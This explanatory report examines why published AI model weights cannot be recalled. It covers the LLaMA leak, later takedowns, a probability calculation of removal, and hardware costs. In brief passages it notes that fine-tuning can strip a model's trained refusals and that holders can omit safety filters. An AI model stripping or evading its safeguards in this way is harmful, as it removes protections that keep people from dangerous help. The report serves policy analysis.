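# Why published AI model weights cannot be recalled, and how this compares with emitted carbon dioxide

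## What are model weights, and what does a developer give up by publishing them?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine what the model does. Developers such as OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek produce them through training, an expensive process in which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers until the model gives good answers. The weights are then stored in files. Some developers keep these files private and offer the model only through a website or an app. Others publish them, so anyone can download a copy and run the model on their own computer. Publication lets outsiders study the model and adapt it to needs its developer never considered. A persistent objection is that a developer who later regrets publishing the weights cannot recall the copies. Similarly, shutting down a power station that emits carbon dioxide prevents further emissions but does not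 remove earlier ones from the atmosphere. How similar the two cases are depends first on exactly what the developer releases.

### What the files contain

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of the connection between two units. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, and it repeats this across billions or trillions of examples. The weights stay fixed when training ends.

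The finished file contains long tables of numbers, with no readable text or written rules. The same numbers hold both the model's knowledge and its trained tendency to refuse certain requests, so anyone who can edit them can change that tendency. To run the model, a user also needs some small companion files. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if its developer supplies these too: the tokenizer (which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes), a description of the network's layout, and enough code to run it.

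Developers state a model's size in parameters, the numbers set during training, nearly all of which are weights. Multiplying the number of parameters by the bytes used to store each one gives the size of the main file. Two bytes per parameter is common, and quantization, which stores the numbers less precisely, can reduce this to about half a byte. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes and 3.5 gigabytes at half a byte. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes and 500 gigabytes, respectively. The smallest of these files fits on a cheap memory stick, and the largest fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive.

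The file sizes of real models are close to what this rule predicts. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters and a file of 60.8 gibibytes, or about 65 gigabytes. At half a byte per parameter, the file would be 58 gigabytes. It is larger because OpenAI's format uses slightly more than half a byte per parameter, and OpenAI applied it to most of the weights but not all. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and a file of about 14 gigabytes. In the tests reported in *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025), which ran the same model at two bytes per parameter, it occupied 41.8 gigabytes of memory, exactly as the rule predicts. Kimi K3, a much larger model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. That works out at roughly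 1.5 terabytes.

Storing a model's weights is easier than running the model, because a computer has to keep the weights in fast memory while it works. OpenAI says its smaller model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has, and its larger one fits on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes. Kimi K3 would need at least nineteen such processors just to hold its weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude from such hardware demands that misuse of the very largest open models is mainly a concern with well-resourced actors. People without the hardware to run a model can still keep a copy of its weights.

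Model weights take far more work to produce than to copy. By OpenAI's count, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about 240 years of work for a single processor. Downloading an exact copy of the weights over a 100-megabit home connection takes about an hour and a half.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is one that users reach only through a service run by its provider, who keeps the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to use and alter. Whether a model can be recalled depends only on whether users send requests to someone else's machine or have their own copy of the weights.

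Many people call open-weight models "open source", but the term usually overstates what the developer has shared. The training data and training code tend to stay private, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they don't need to because they can copy it. A licence may forbid certain uses, but enforcing it depends on contracts and courts. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms prohibited this.

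Weights become public through a release, when the developer publishes them deliberately, or a leak, when someone publishes them against the developer's wishes, as happened to Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. After a leak the developer is in much the same position as after a release, except that it never had the chance to examine the model with publication in mind.

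Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, such as medical notes or texts in a language that the original handles badly. A derivative is any model made by altering or further training published weights, including by fine-tuning. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Some safeguards are part of the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse. Others are separate from the model, such as a filter that reads each question and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. A person who runs the model at home can leave out the filter, and fine-tuning can remove the trained refusals.

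### The powers that end with a download

The provider of a hosted model can control its use only because every request goes to the provider's computers and every answer comes from them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that this lets the provider monitor use, limit it, detect and investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The provider loses each of these powers over a downloaded copy for a slightly different reason.

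| Power | While the provider hosts the model | For a copy on someone else's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Staff and automated systems can examine requests and answers for signs of abuse. | Requests never leave the holder's machine, and the developer may not know that the copy exists. |
| Limit | The provider caps the number of requests per account and filters what goes in and out. | The holder's hardware sets the only cap, and the holder decides whether to use a filter. |
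| Patch | The provider corrects the model or its filters once, and every user gets the new version. | The developer can publish a corrected version, but the holder is free to keep the old one. |
| Ban a user | The provider closes the account. | The holder needs no account. |
| Withdraw the model | The provider switches the service off for everyone. | The developer can delete its own download page, and existing copies keep working. |

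Developers who publish weights draw the same contrast as Toh and Jain, who argue for controlled access and so might be suspected of overstating it. OpenAI warned in the model card for its own release that attackers could retrain the models for harm and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework with staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models, also write that a developer can no longer see how a model is used once its weights are published.

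Hosting gives a provider these powers but doesn't guarantee that they work. Tse and colleagues note that providers see only a narrow part of what their customers do with the answers. Some providers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, and customers have overridden the models' safeguards that way. Still, a provider who notices a problem can act on it in ways that a developer who has published the weights cannot.

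After publication, these powers pass to whoever runs a copy. A hospital that installs an open-weight model can log its staff's requests, filter them and switch the model off. Its patient records also never leave the building, and no outside company can change or retire the model overnight. OpenAI tells businesses that build on its open models that some of them will have to add their own protections to match those of its hosted products. Moonshot offers the weights of Kimi K3 but also sells access to it through a service, and it keeps every power in the table over that service's customers. A developer gives up control over people who hold their own copy, including anyone who downloaded it to escape control.

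A developer that publishes its weights still has a few weak ways to track how people use and modify the model. Tse and colleagues describe watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns in a model's output, and fingerprints, which let an investigator trace a derivative back to its source model. Both are harder to maintain against someone who has the weights. The developer can also study abuse of comparable hosted models, on the assumption that people misuse downloaded ones in similar ways, and watch the derivatives that others post publicly. These methods may alert the developer to a problem, but they can't stop a copy from running.

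### What the International AI Safety Report 2026 says about irreversibility

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states in its key findings on open-weight models, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." More than 100 experts advised on the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. In the longer discussion, Bengio and colleagues explain that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The previous year's edition contained almost the same sentence about recalling weights, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote in *Deep Ignorance*.

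Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people go to find models, can delete a model from their sites. According to Bengio and colleagues, deletion makes copies hard for some people to find and is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. It does not stop a motivated person if someone has stored the files or uploaded them elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues add that companies that build products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and the developer cannot make them adopt a correction.

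These claims are not equally well supported. That nobody can delete every copy follows from how files and the internet work, and hardly needs an experiment. How much a takedown hinders casual users is an empirical question, and the report relies on a single source with ties to the AI industry to answer it. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. It acknowledges that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

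Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any later date but cannot withdraw them once they are published. Özcan and colleagues say open-weight models have "no undo button". Both are right about the files, but a developer who regrets a release may also want to undo other effects of it.

### Copies, access and harm

Suppose that a month after a release the developer discovers that its model is unusually good at breaking into a common type of server.

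To recall published weights, a developer would have to end the use of every copy, which requires knowing where each copy is and having some power over each person who has one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's return to an earlier version of its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025 with its release of gpt-oss-120b, which it could not have reversed and which was drawing over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. A download count does not show how many people still have the file or whom they passed it to. Holders do delete models to free up space, so the number of copies can fall, but nobody can show that it has reached zero, and anyone with a surviving copy can make more. The obstacle is practical. If two known colleagues had downloaded the file and the developer noticed within the hour, it could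 ask them to erase it, but after a month of public availability there is no list of everyone who has the file.

A developer that cannot recall a model might still make it harder to get by taking down its own download page and asking platforms to remove mirrors, which are copies that other people offer for download. Casper and colleagues say such steps can make a model much less accessible, but that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. The effect probably depends a good deal on the model's size. A 3.5-gigabyte file can be shared through an emailed link or on a memory stick. A 1.5-terabyte file needs a host willing to pay for the traffic and a user with a rack of expensive processors, so closing a few large sites and services might keep most people from getting or running the model, even though copies would still exist.

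The developer presumably cares most about the harm, which can end while copies of the model remain or continue after they are gone. If the maker of the server repairs the flaw and its customers install the repair, that attack stops working, even though every copy of the model still exists and is free to download. Records stolen in the meantime would remain stolen even if every copy disappeared. Whether a harm can be undone depends partly on its kind, since a bank can refund a fraud but nobody can reverse a death. It also depends on people outside AI development. Bengio and colleagues list measures such people can take, including keeping offline backups to restore a company's systems after a cyberattack and stockpiling vaccines for use after a biological attack.

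Permanent copies do not imply permanent harm. A weak model may circulate for decades without hurting anyone, while a hosted model can contribute to irreparable harm in the week before its provider switches it off. If an open model turns out after release to be unacceptably dangerous, Tse and colleagues recommend shifting to responses across the wider ecosystem. In practice, this means trying to limit access and harm, since the developer can no longer remove the copies.

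## What happened after LLaMA leaked in 2023?

In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, leaked. Meta had meant to share them only with researchers it approved, and it asked websites to remove them. Those requests are on public record, so the leak is a useful test of the claim that nobody can recall published weights. Meta failed to recall them, even though it reacted within two hours at one point. The evidence that the leak caused serious harm is much weaker than the evidence that the recall failed.

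### From approved researchers to a public torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence ruled out commercial use, and the company would grant access case by case to academics and to people in government, civil society and industry laboratories. Applicants filled in an online form, and Meta emailed a download link to those it approved, according to the instructions in its code repository, *LLaMA*.

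This arrangement fell between hosting a model and releasing its weights openly. Meta chose who received the weights, but each approved researcher got the complete files and could copy them. Many other people wanted them too. *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced the models, reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks despite being more than ten times smaller.

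About a week after Meta announced LLaMA, someone posted the weights as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date the post to Friday 3 March, while Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* says Thursday evening and gives the user's name as "llamanon". Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's code repository, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had both versions, told The Verge that the leaked files matched the official ones.

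A torrent is a way of sharing large files without a central server. The person who starts one publishes a small file or link that contains a digital fingerprint of the weights, but no part of the weights themselves. A torrent program uses the fingerprint to find other computers that have the files. It downloads pieces from many of them at once, checks each piece for errors and passes it on to others, so people who download the files usually help distribute them.

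Deleting the 4chan post would remove one place to find the torrent link, but computers already using the torrent would keep exchanging pieces of the files. To stop them, Meta would have to identify each owner and persuade or compel them separately, in whatever country they live. A torrent stops working if everyone with a full copy stops sharing, but those people still have the files, and any of them can start a new one.

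The LLaMA torrent also contained, probably by accident, the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn, found the link while he waited for the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. The link still worked, and he could download the files directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second. In an interview transcript that he published, Presser says Meta shut off the link within two hours of his announcing it. By then he had his own copy. About 90 minutes later he had uploaded it to a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare and changed his download script to fetch the weights from there.

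Offering files this large is usually expensive because most storage companies charge for every gigabyte downloaded. Cloudflare's service had no such charge, so Presser could offer all four models, 235 gigabytes in total, to anyone. He assumed that thousands of people downloaded them but gave no count. Meta had full control over its own link and switched it off quickly, but one person had already finished downloading, which was enough for the models to spread.

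### Meta's requests to Hugging Face and GitHub

By about 7 March, Meta had also asked Hugging Face to take down LLaMA material. A Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, told users about one such request in *Legal issue(s)* and invited Meta and the page's owner to discuss it publicly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

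On 20 March a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, where programmers share code. The notice concerned Presser's repository, llama-dl, and its forks, which are copies in other users' accounts. The firm had looked at some of the forks and said it believed all or most of them infringed Meta's rights in the same way. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, including Presser's original.

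GitHub's takedown removed 403 repositories of directions for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves. An archived copy of *llama-dl* contains two files, a page of instructions and a short script that downloads the weights from elsewhere. The forks would have contained the same script unless their owners had changed it. The weights were on Cloudflare's servers, in the torrent and on the computers of everyone who had already downloaded them. The takedown may have made LLaMA harder for newcomers to find, but even that effect could have been temporary. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says that GitHub will restore disputed content 10 to 14 days after its owner contests a notice, unless the copyright holder goes to court.

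New copies kept appearing. A torrent dated 4 April, two weeks after the notice to GitHub, offered all four models in a format that worked with other popular software. *LLaMA-7B-HF*, a Hugging Face page by Neko-Institute-of-Science, advertised the torrent and was still online in November 2024. Meta presumably had little reason to object by then, since it had openly released a successor in July 2023. So although Meta clearly couldn't recover the copies, the case doesn't show how far a determined campaign against download sites might have reduced access.

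### What developers built in March 2023

Most people who downloaded LLaMA in the first week could do little with it. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the main constraint and that most people couldn't run the largest version. Within days, programmers removed much of this constraint for the smallest version by writing llama.cpp, a free program that runs the models on ordinary computers and can use quantized weights, which take up less memory.

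Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* gives a day-by-day account. On 11 March a user reported running the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, with 4 gigabytes of memory. It took ten seconds to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Two days later someone had the model running on a phone at 26 seconds per token, and by 14 March an older phone took only one second per token.

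LLaMA was also awkward to use because Meta had trained it only to continue a text, not to follow instructions. On 13 March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply others could change that. The Stanford University team gave an OpenAI model 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had it generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on the generated examples, which took three hours on eight data-centre processors and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison with the OpenAI model, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89, although the judges were five of the students who had built it.

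The Stanford team published its data and method but held back Alpaca's weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It also ran a public demo with a filter against harmful content. *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (The Stanford Daily, 2023) reports that the team shut the demo down on 21 March because of hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies. This ended access to the hosted version, but anyone who had LLaMA's weights could still build a very similar model for about $100, because the training examples, which were the expensive part, were free to download.

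Legal pressure on such projects might have just moved them elsewhere. OpenAI's terms forbade people to use its models' answers to develop competitors. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, predicting that if OpenAI stopped companies from selling imitations, the weights of those imitations would turn up on the file-sharing system BitTorrent. He was guessing, as no court had yet ruled on such terms.

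Unlike Stanford, another group of academics published its weights. On 30 March the Vicuna Team (2023) announced Vicuna, a version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The training cost around $300 and took one day on eight processors, or 192 processor-hours. Meta had used 135,000 processor-hours to train the original, about 700 times as many. The team claimed that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but it used GPT-4 as the judge and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

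The team acknowledged that it had not done enough to make Vicuna safe. It used an OpenAI filter to block inappropriate requests to its online demo, but the downloadable weights came without one.

### What depended on the leak

Much of this could have happened without the leak, because Meta was already giving approved researchers access to the weights. The Alpaca and Vicuna teams worked at universities, which Meta's access programme was meant to serve. Neither said that it had used leaked files, and the Alpaca team, at Stanford, thanked Meta for releasing the models and accepted its licence terms. llama.cpp contained no weights, and an approved researcher could have written and used it. On 5 April, Justine (2023), a programmer who worked on llama.cpp, was still telling new users to request access from Meta.

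The leak mattered most to people whom Meta had not approved or would have turned away, because they could now get the weights without giving a name, describing a research purpose or accepting a licence. According to Fortune (2024), the leaked model became popular with developers, who liked that it was free and as good as anything else available. A programmer with approved access could write llama.cpp, but hobbyists needed the weights to try it on their phones. It is unknown how many hobbyists used the leaked copy.

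Meta might have lost control of the weights even without the post on 4chan. It had given complete copies to an undisclosed number of people, and any of them could have passed the files on. Approved researchers could also publish derivatives, as the Vicuna team did, and a fine-tuned model retains nearly everything the original can do. The spread had already begun, and the leak probably sped it up by weeks or months, although nobody can check this. Biderman told The Verge that abusing a company's good-faith attempt to share technology would make others less willing to release theirs.

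### Meta's response, the senators' letter and Llama 2

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its approach still balanced responsibility with openness. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023), published in Fortune on 8 March, reported that the company would continue its open research practices.

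On 6 June, three months after the leak, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about it. They accepted that open models help research and competition, but complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak and seemed to have released LLaMA without any meaningful assessment of the risk. They also pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which a swindler poses as someone's son and asks for money, whereas LLaMA wrote it.

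The senators asked Meta to explain by 15 June how many researchers had received the weights, what it had done to keep them from spreading and how it was tracking their use. If Meta replied in writing, the reply does not appear to be public. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science.

Some experts thought the senators had exaggerated the danger. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models and that releasing it was not an unacceptable risk. He added that the release had made little difference to the spread of such models, because a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since published a better one, Falcon. That argument is reasonable for June but weaker for March, when, according to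 CyberScoop, LLaMA was the most powerful language model available to the public.

On 18 July 2023 Meta openly released the next generation, Llama 2, in sizes of up to 70 billion parameters. According to Fortune, two of Meta's senior researchers, Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, had argued inside the company for a wide release because they believed outside developers would improve the model faster and at lower cost. The popularity of the leaked model may have helped their case. But Meta had been publishing research models before the leak and defended the practice throughout, so the leak can't be said to have forced the release.

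### Predicted harm and documented harm

Soon after the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", The Verge reported. CyberScoop quoted the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each one in wide circulation raised the chance that someone would discover a truly dangerous ability in it. CyberScoop itself mentioned the risk of malware and instructions for making explosives.

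Others doubted that much would happen. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, but that there seemed to be no documented cases. They were discussing language models in general, and they excluded student cheating and low-quality AI journalism because the people responsible did not intend harm. In the notes to his download script, Presser recalled similar alarm in 2019 about the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. He wrote that he and everyone else had since stopped worrying about it. Presser was not neutral, since he had just helped to distribute LLaMA, but he accepted that such models might become dangerous within ten years.

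The misuse recorded in the first months was minor by comparison. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot, and other users got it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, so this case didn't depend on the leak. In June, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, who had every reason to list the worst known abuses, cited people who used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. They also cited the false and troubling answers that Alpaca gave before Stanford shut down its demo. On fraud and cybercrime, they said only that such uses were easy to imagine.

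This record covers just over three months and would probably contain little evidence of misuse even if misuse had been common. Meta could not monitor the leaked copies, and people who receive a phishing email cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether one did. There is also reason to think that much of the predicted spam never came. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped to build a widely used anti-spam system, told VentureBeat that spammers had far cheaper ways to write their messages. He also ran a company that developed open models, so he had a stake in the issue.

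The LLaMA leak is therefore much better evidence that published weights cannot be recalled than it is for any claim about harm. Meta could not get the weights back, even though it could switch off its own link and major platforms acted on its requests. It remains unproven that anyone suffered serious harm they would have avoided without the leak, and there is little sign of such harm in the early record. LLaMA was a weak model by today's standards, so this is little reassurance about later leaks.

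## Can published weights be taken down?

LLaMA, a research model, spread through a torrent and a few websites. Today's popular open-weight models are also stored on competing hosting platforms, in company data centres and on private disks in many countries. Developers and platforms have removed several models since 2023, but in the best-known cases other people kept offering copies. Removal can still keep many people from using a model, particularly one that needs expensive hardware, so a takedown may be worth trying even when it cannot recall the model.

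### Where the copies are

Huang (2026), chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models. He was announcing that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and US Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution channel for AI.

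Hugging Face's owner decides which models stay on the site, and because the site is the dominant host, governments have one obvious company to ask for removals. Nvidia has reason to resist such requests because it sells the chips that people use to run open models. Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting open-weight models from every developer, and Nvidia had signed an industry letter in July 2026 opposing broad restrictions on them. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*, the signatories accepted that developers have less control over a model after release, but wanted targeted safeguards rather than broad restrictions.

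Download counts for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b give an idea of how many copies of a popular model can exist. Casper and colleagues reported 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, and later counts are higher. A copy of OpenAI's page on the site from March 2026 shows 4,624,125 downloads in the previous month. DEV.co's *gpt-oss-120b*, a vendor's page that repeats Hugging Face's figures, gave 4.3 million for a 30-day period in mid-2026.

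Hugging Face counts requests for files, so a company whose servers fetch the model every time they restart adds many downloads. But even if only one download in a thousand gave a lasting copy to someone new, the monthly total recorded in March would still represent more than 4,600 such copies.

If OpenAI deleted its own page for gpt-oss-120b, the copies that others offer under their own names would remain. The software company Red Hat has a mirror, Red Hat AI's *gpt-oss-120b*. Unsloth's *gpt-oss-120b-GGUF* contains 1.01 terabytes of versions compressed to different degrees. The catalogue of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, lists 90,400 downloads for LM Studio's *gpt-oss-120b*. A user named 66ton99 converted LM Studio's version into a format for Apple computers and posted it as *gpt-oss-120b*, which had 479 downloads in a month.

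OpenAI could not claim that these copies infringe its copyright, a claim Meta made about copies of LLaMA in 2023. OpenAI's model page, *gpt-oss-120b*, lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and share the files. OpenAI cannot revoke that permission from people who keep to the licence's terms. It could ask Hugging Face to delete the mirrors, but it would have no obvious grounds to demand it.

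If Hugging Face agreed, it could find exact copies automatically by comparing the files' digital fingerprints. Compressing or converting a model changes these fingerprints, so staff would have to look for those versions by name or description. Derivatives would be harder still because there can be so many. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has passed one billion downloads and is the basis of roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face.

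Beyond Hugging Face, different people control the copies, and often nobody else knows that they have them.

| Where the copy is | Who can remove it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The company, across all accounts | Users can upload the files again or post altered versions. |
| ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting platform in China | Alibaba | Foreign courts and regulators have little power over it. |
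| A torrent | Each person who shares the files | There is no central server to switch off. |
| A company's own or rented servers | The company, or a cloud provider that closes its account | A cloud provider may not know which models its customers run. |
| A private disk | Its owner | Nobody else may know that the copy exists. |

Private copies take little storage space. Even OpenAI's full folder for gpt-oss-120b, which holds the weights in more than one format, is only 196 gigabytes.

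### Removals since 2023

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of WizardLM-2 and took them down within about a day, but copies remained available. The team said it had accidentally skipped a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release. People had already downloaded the weights under an Apache licence. They uploaded copies to Hugging Face, the site from which Microsoft had removed the originals, and commercial services sold access to the largest version. The team had not reported finding anything dangerous in the model, so the case doesn't show whether the copies caused harm.

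In August 2024, the company Runway deleted the Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that had been public for almost two years. Runway gave no public explanation. Eight months earlier, researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in the dataset that supplied the model's training pictures. Many programs that fetched the model automatically from Runway's page stopped working. Users then set up a mirror on Hugging Face under a new account, and programmers could repair their software by changing the address.

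Mass removals have had a similar result. Civitai, a site where people share image models, stopped hosting models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Most of these were small add-on files that make an image generator produce a particular person's likeness, and people had used some of them to make sexual images without that person's consent. Users had saved many of the files and moved thousands of them to Hugging Face. The removal probably meant fewer people came across such models by chance, but anyone who knew where to look could still get them.

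In a fourth well-known case, the developer made no serious attempt to have the weights removed. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted "miqu", a compressed version of a model by the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked it, and suggested on the Hugging Face page that the user might credit Mistral. The files stayed online, and other people built derivatives from them. Mistral had little to gain from removing the files because the model was already old, so the case isn't evidence of how well a serious attempt would have worked.

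These cases probably make takedowns look less effective than they are. People remember WizardLM-2 because copies of it survived. If a developer deletes a model that only a dozen people have downloaded, every copy may well disappear within a few years, and nobody will write about it. Also, none of these developers or platforms spent months pursuing copies across the internet. The cases still show that removing a popular model from its original page does not remove it from the internet, even when the developer acts within a day.

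### The odds of removing every copy

A simple calculation shows why a recall can fail even when nearly every removal succeeds. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of a model and each has a 99% chance of disappearing, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all of them disappear is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

If a developer tries to remove 1,000 copies of the weights, and each attempt independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance of removing them all is about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten copies would survive. At the same success rate, the chance of complete removal falls below one half at 69 copies. To have an even chance of removing all 1,000, the developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 1,400 per copy.

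The calculation assumes that the removals are independent, but Hugging Face can delete hundreds of copies with one decision. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 copies are on its site and have a 99% chance of disappearing as a group, while the other ten still have a 99% chance each. The chance of removing everything is then 0.99^11, or about 90%, so a recall can look almost easy when most copies are in one place.

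But the owners of copies outside the main platform are also the least likely to cooperate. If each of those ten owners has only a 50% chance of deleting the file, the chance of complete removal falls from 90% to about 1 in 1,000. Whether or not the removals are independent, the chance of deleting every copy cannot exceed the chance of deleting the most difficult one. A recall therefore fails if even one person is determined to keep the model and no court can reach them.

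The number of copies can also grow. News of a removal may prompt people to download a model before it goes, as Civitai's users did, and any surviving copy can be copied many times. A developer would have to delete copies faster than other people made them and then keep watching for new ones. The figure of 0.00004 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. For a model with millions of downloads, the chance of complete removal is likely to be lower.

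The calculation covers only recall. If ten copies out of a thousand survive on disks that their owners never share, almost no one can get the model. But if one of those ten is on a popular website, the takedown has achieved very little. A developer who wants to reduce use should therefore care much more about how easily people can find the remaining copies than about how many there are.

### What a takedown can still achieve

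Most users download whichever copy is easiest to get. In the figures above, OpenAI's own page had nearly 10,000 times as many monthly downloads as the version by 66ton99, although the two counts come from different dates. This suggests that very few people look for obscure copies while an official one is available. If the official page were removed, many of its users would move to a mirror, but some would presumably give up if finding one took effort.

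An unofficial copy also carries risks for the person who downloads it. Some older file formats for weights can contain hidden code that runs when the user opens the file. Someone may also have altered the model. A user who knows the original's digital fingerprint can check for changes, but most casual users won't. Businesses risk more, because using a withdrawn model may bring legal trouble and its developer will no longer support it.

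In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the United States should ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, and that it could enforce the ban against Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He argues that the ban would drive the models underground, where they would appeal to ordinary companies and users about as little as stolen credit cards do. To the objection that only criminals would then have the models, he replies that governments also ban guns and child pornography, although some people break those laws too.

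The comparison works for a policy that aims to reduce use, but it works less well if a single user could cause a catastrophe. A law that stops 99% of people from having a gun prevents most shootings, but the same success rate with a dangerous model may not stop the one person who would use it to make a biological weapon. MacCarthy also claims that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud provider's servers. That is wrong for small models, which people can share privately and run at home, but closer to the truth for the largest ones.

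### Hardware as a second barrier

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model that is available, because its developer has published it, and one that is accessible, because people have the means to use it. It calculates the cost of running two large open-weight models on one's own equipment, using prices of about $25,000 for a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and $32,000 for one with 141 gigabytes.

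Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, needs at least eight of the smaller processors when compressed to one byte per parameter, and these cost $200,000. At its original two bytes per parameter, it needs eleven, or twelve to handle its longest possible texts. Twelve cost $300,000. DeepSeek's V3 needs eight of the larger processors, which cost $256,000. These figures exclude electricity and the servers that hold the processors.

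The same method gives an even higher price for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The 19 processors needed just to hold its weights would cost about $475,000. Solaiman and colleagues say that a running model tends to need around 20% more memory than its weights take up, which raises the total to 23 processors and $575,000. Almost nobody can run Kimi K3 at home, although it is one of the most capable open models. It took first place on a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day of its launch, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

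Few users need to buy the equipment, though, because they can rent processors by the hour from a cloud provider or pay a company that already runs the model. Both options involve a business that takes payments and keeps records, and a government can order that business to stop. The best argument for attempting takedowns is that a ban on hosting could sharply reduce the use of very large models, even if every copy of the files remained.

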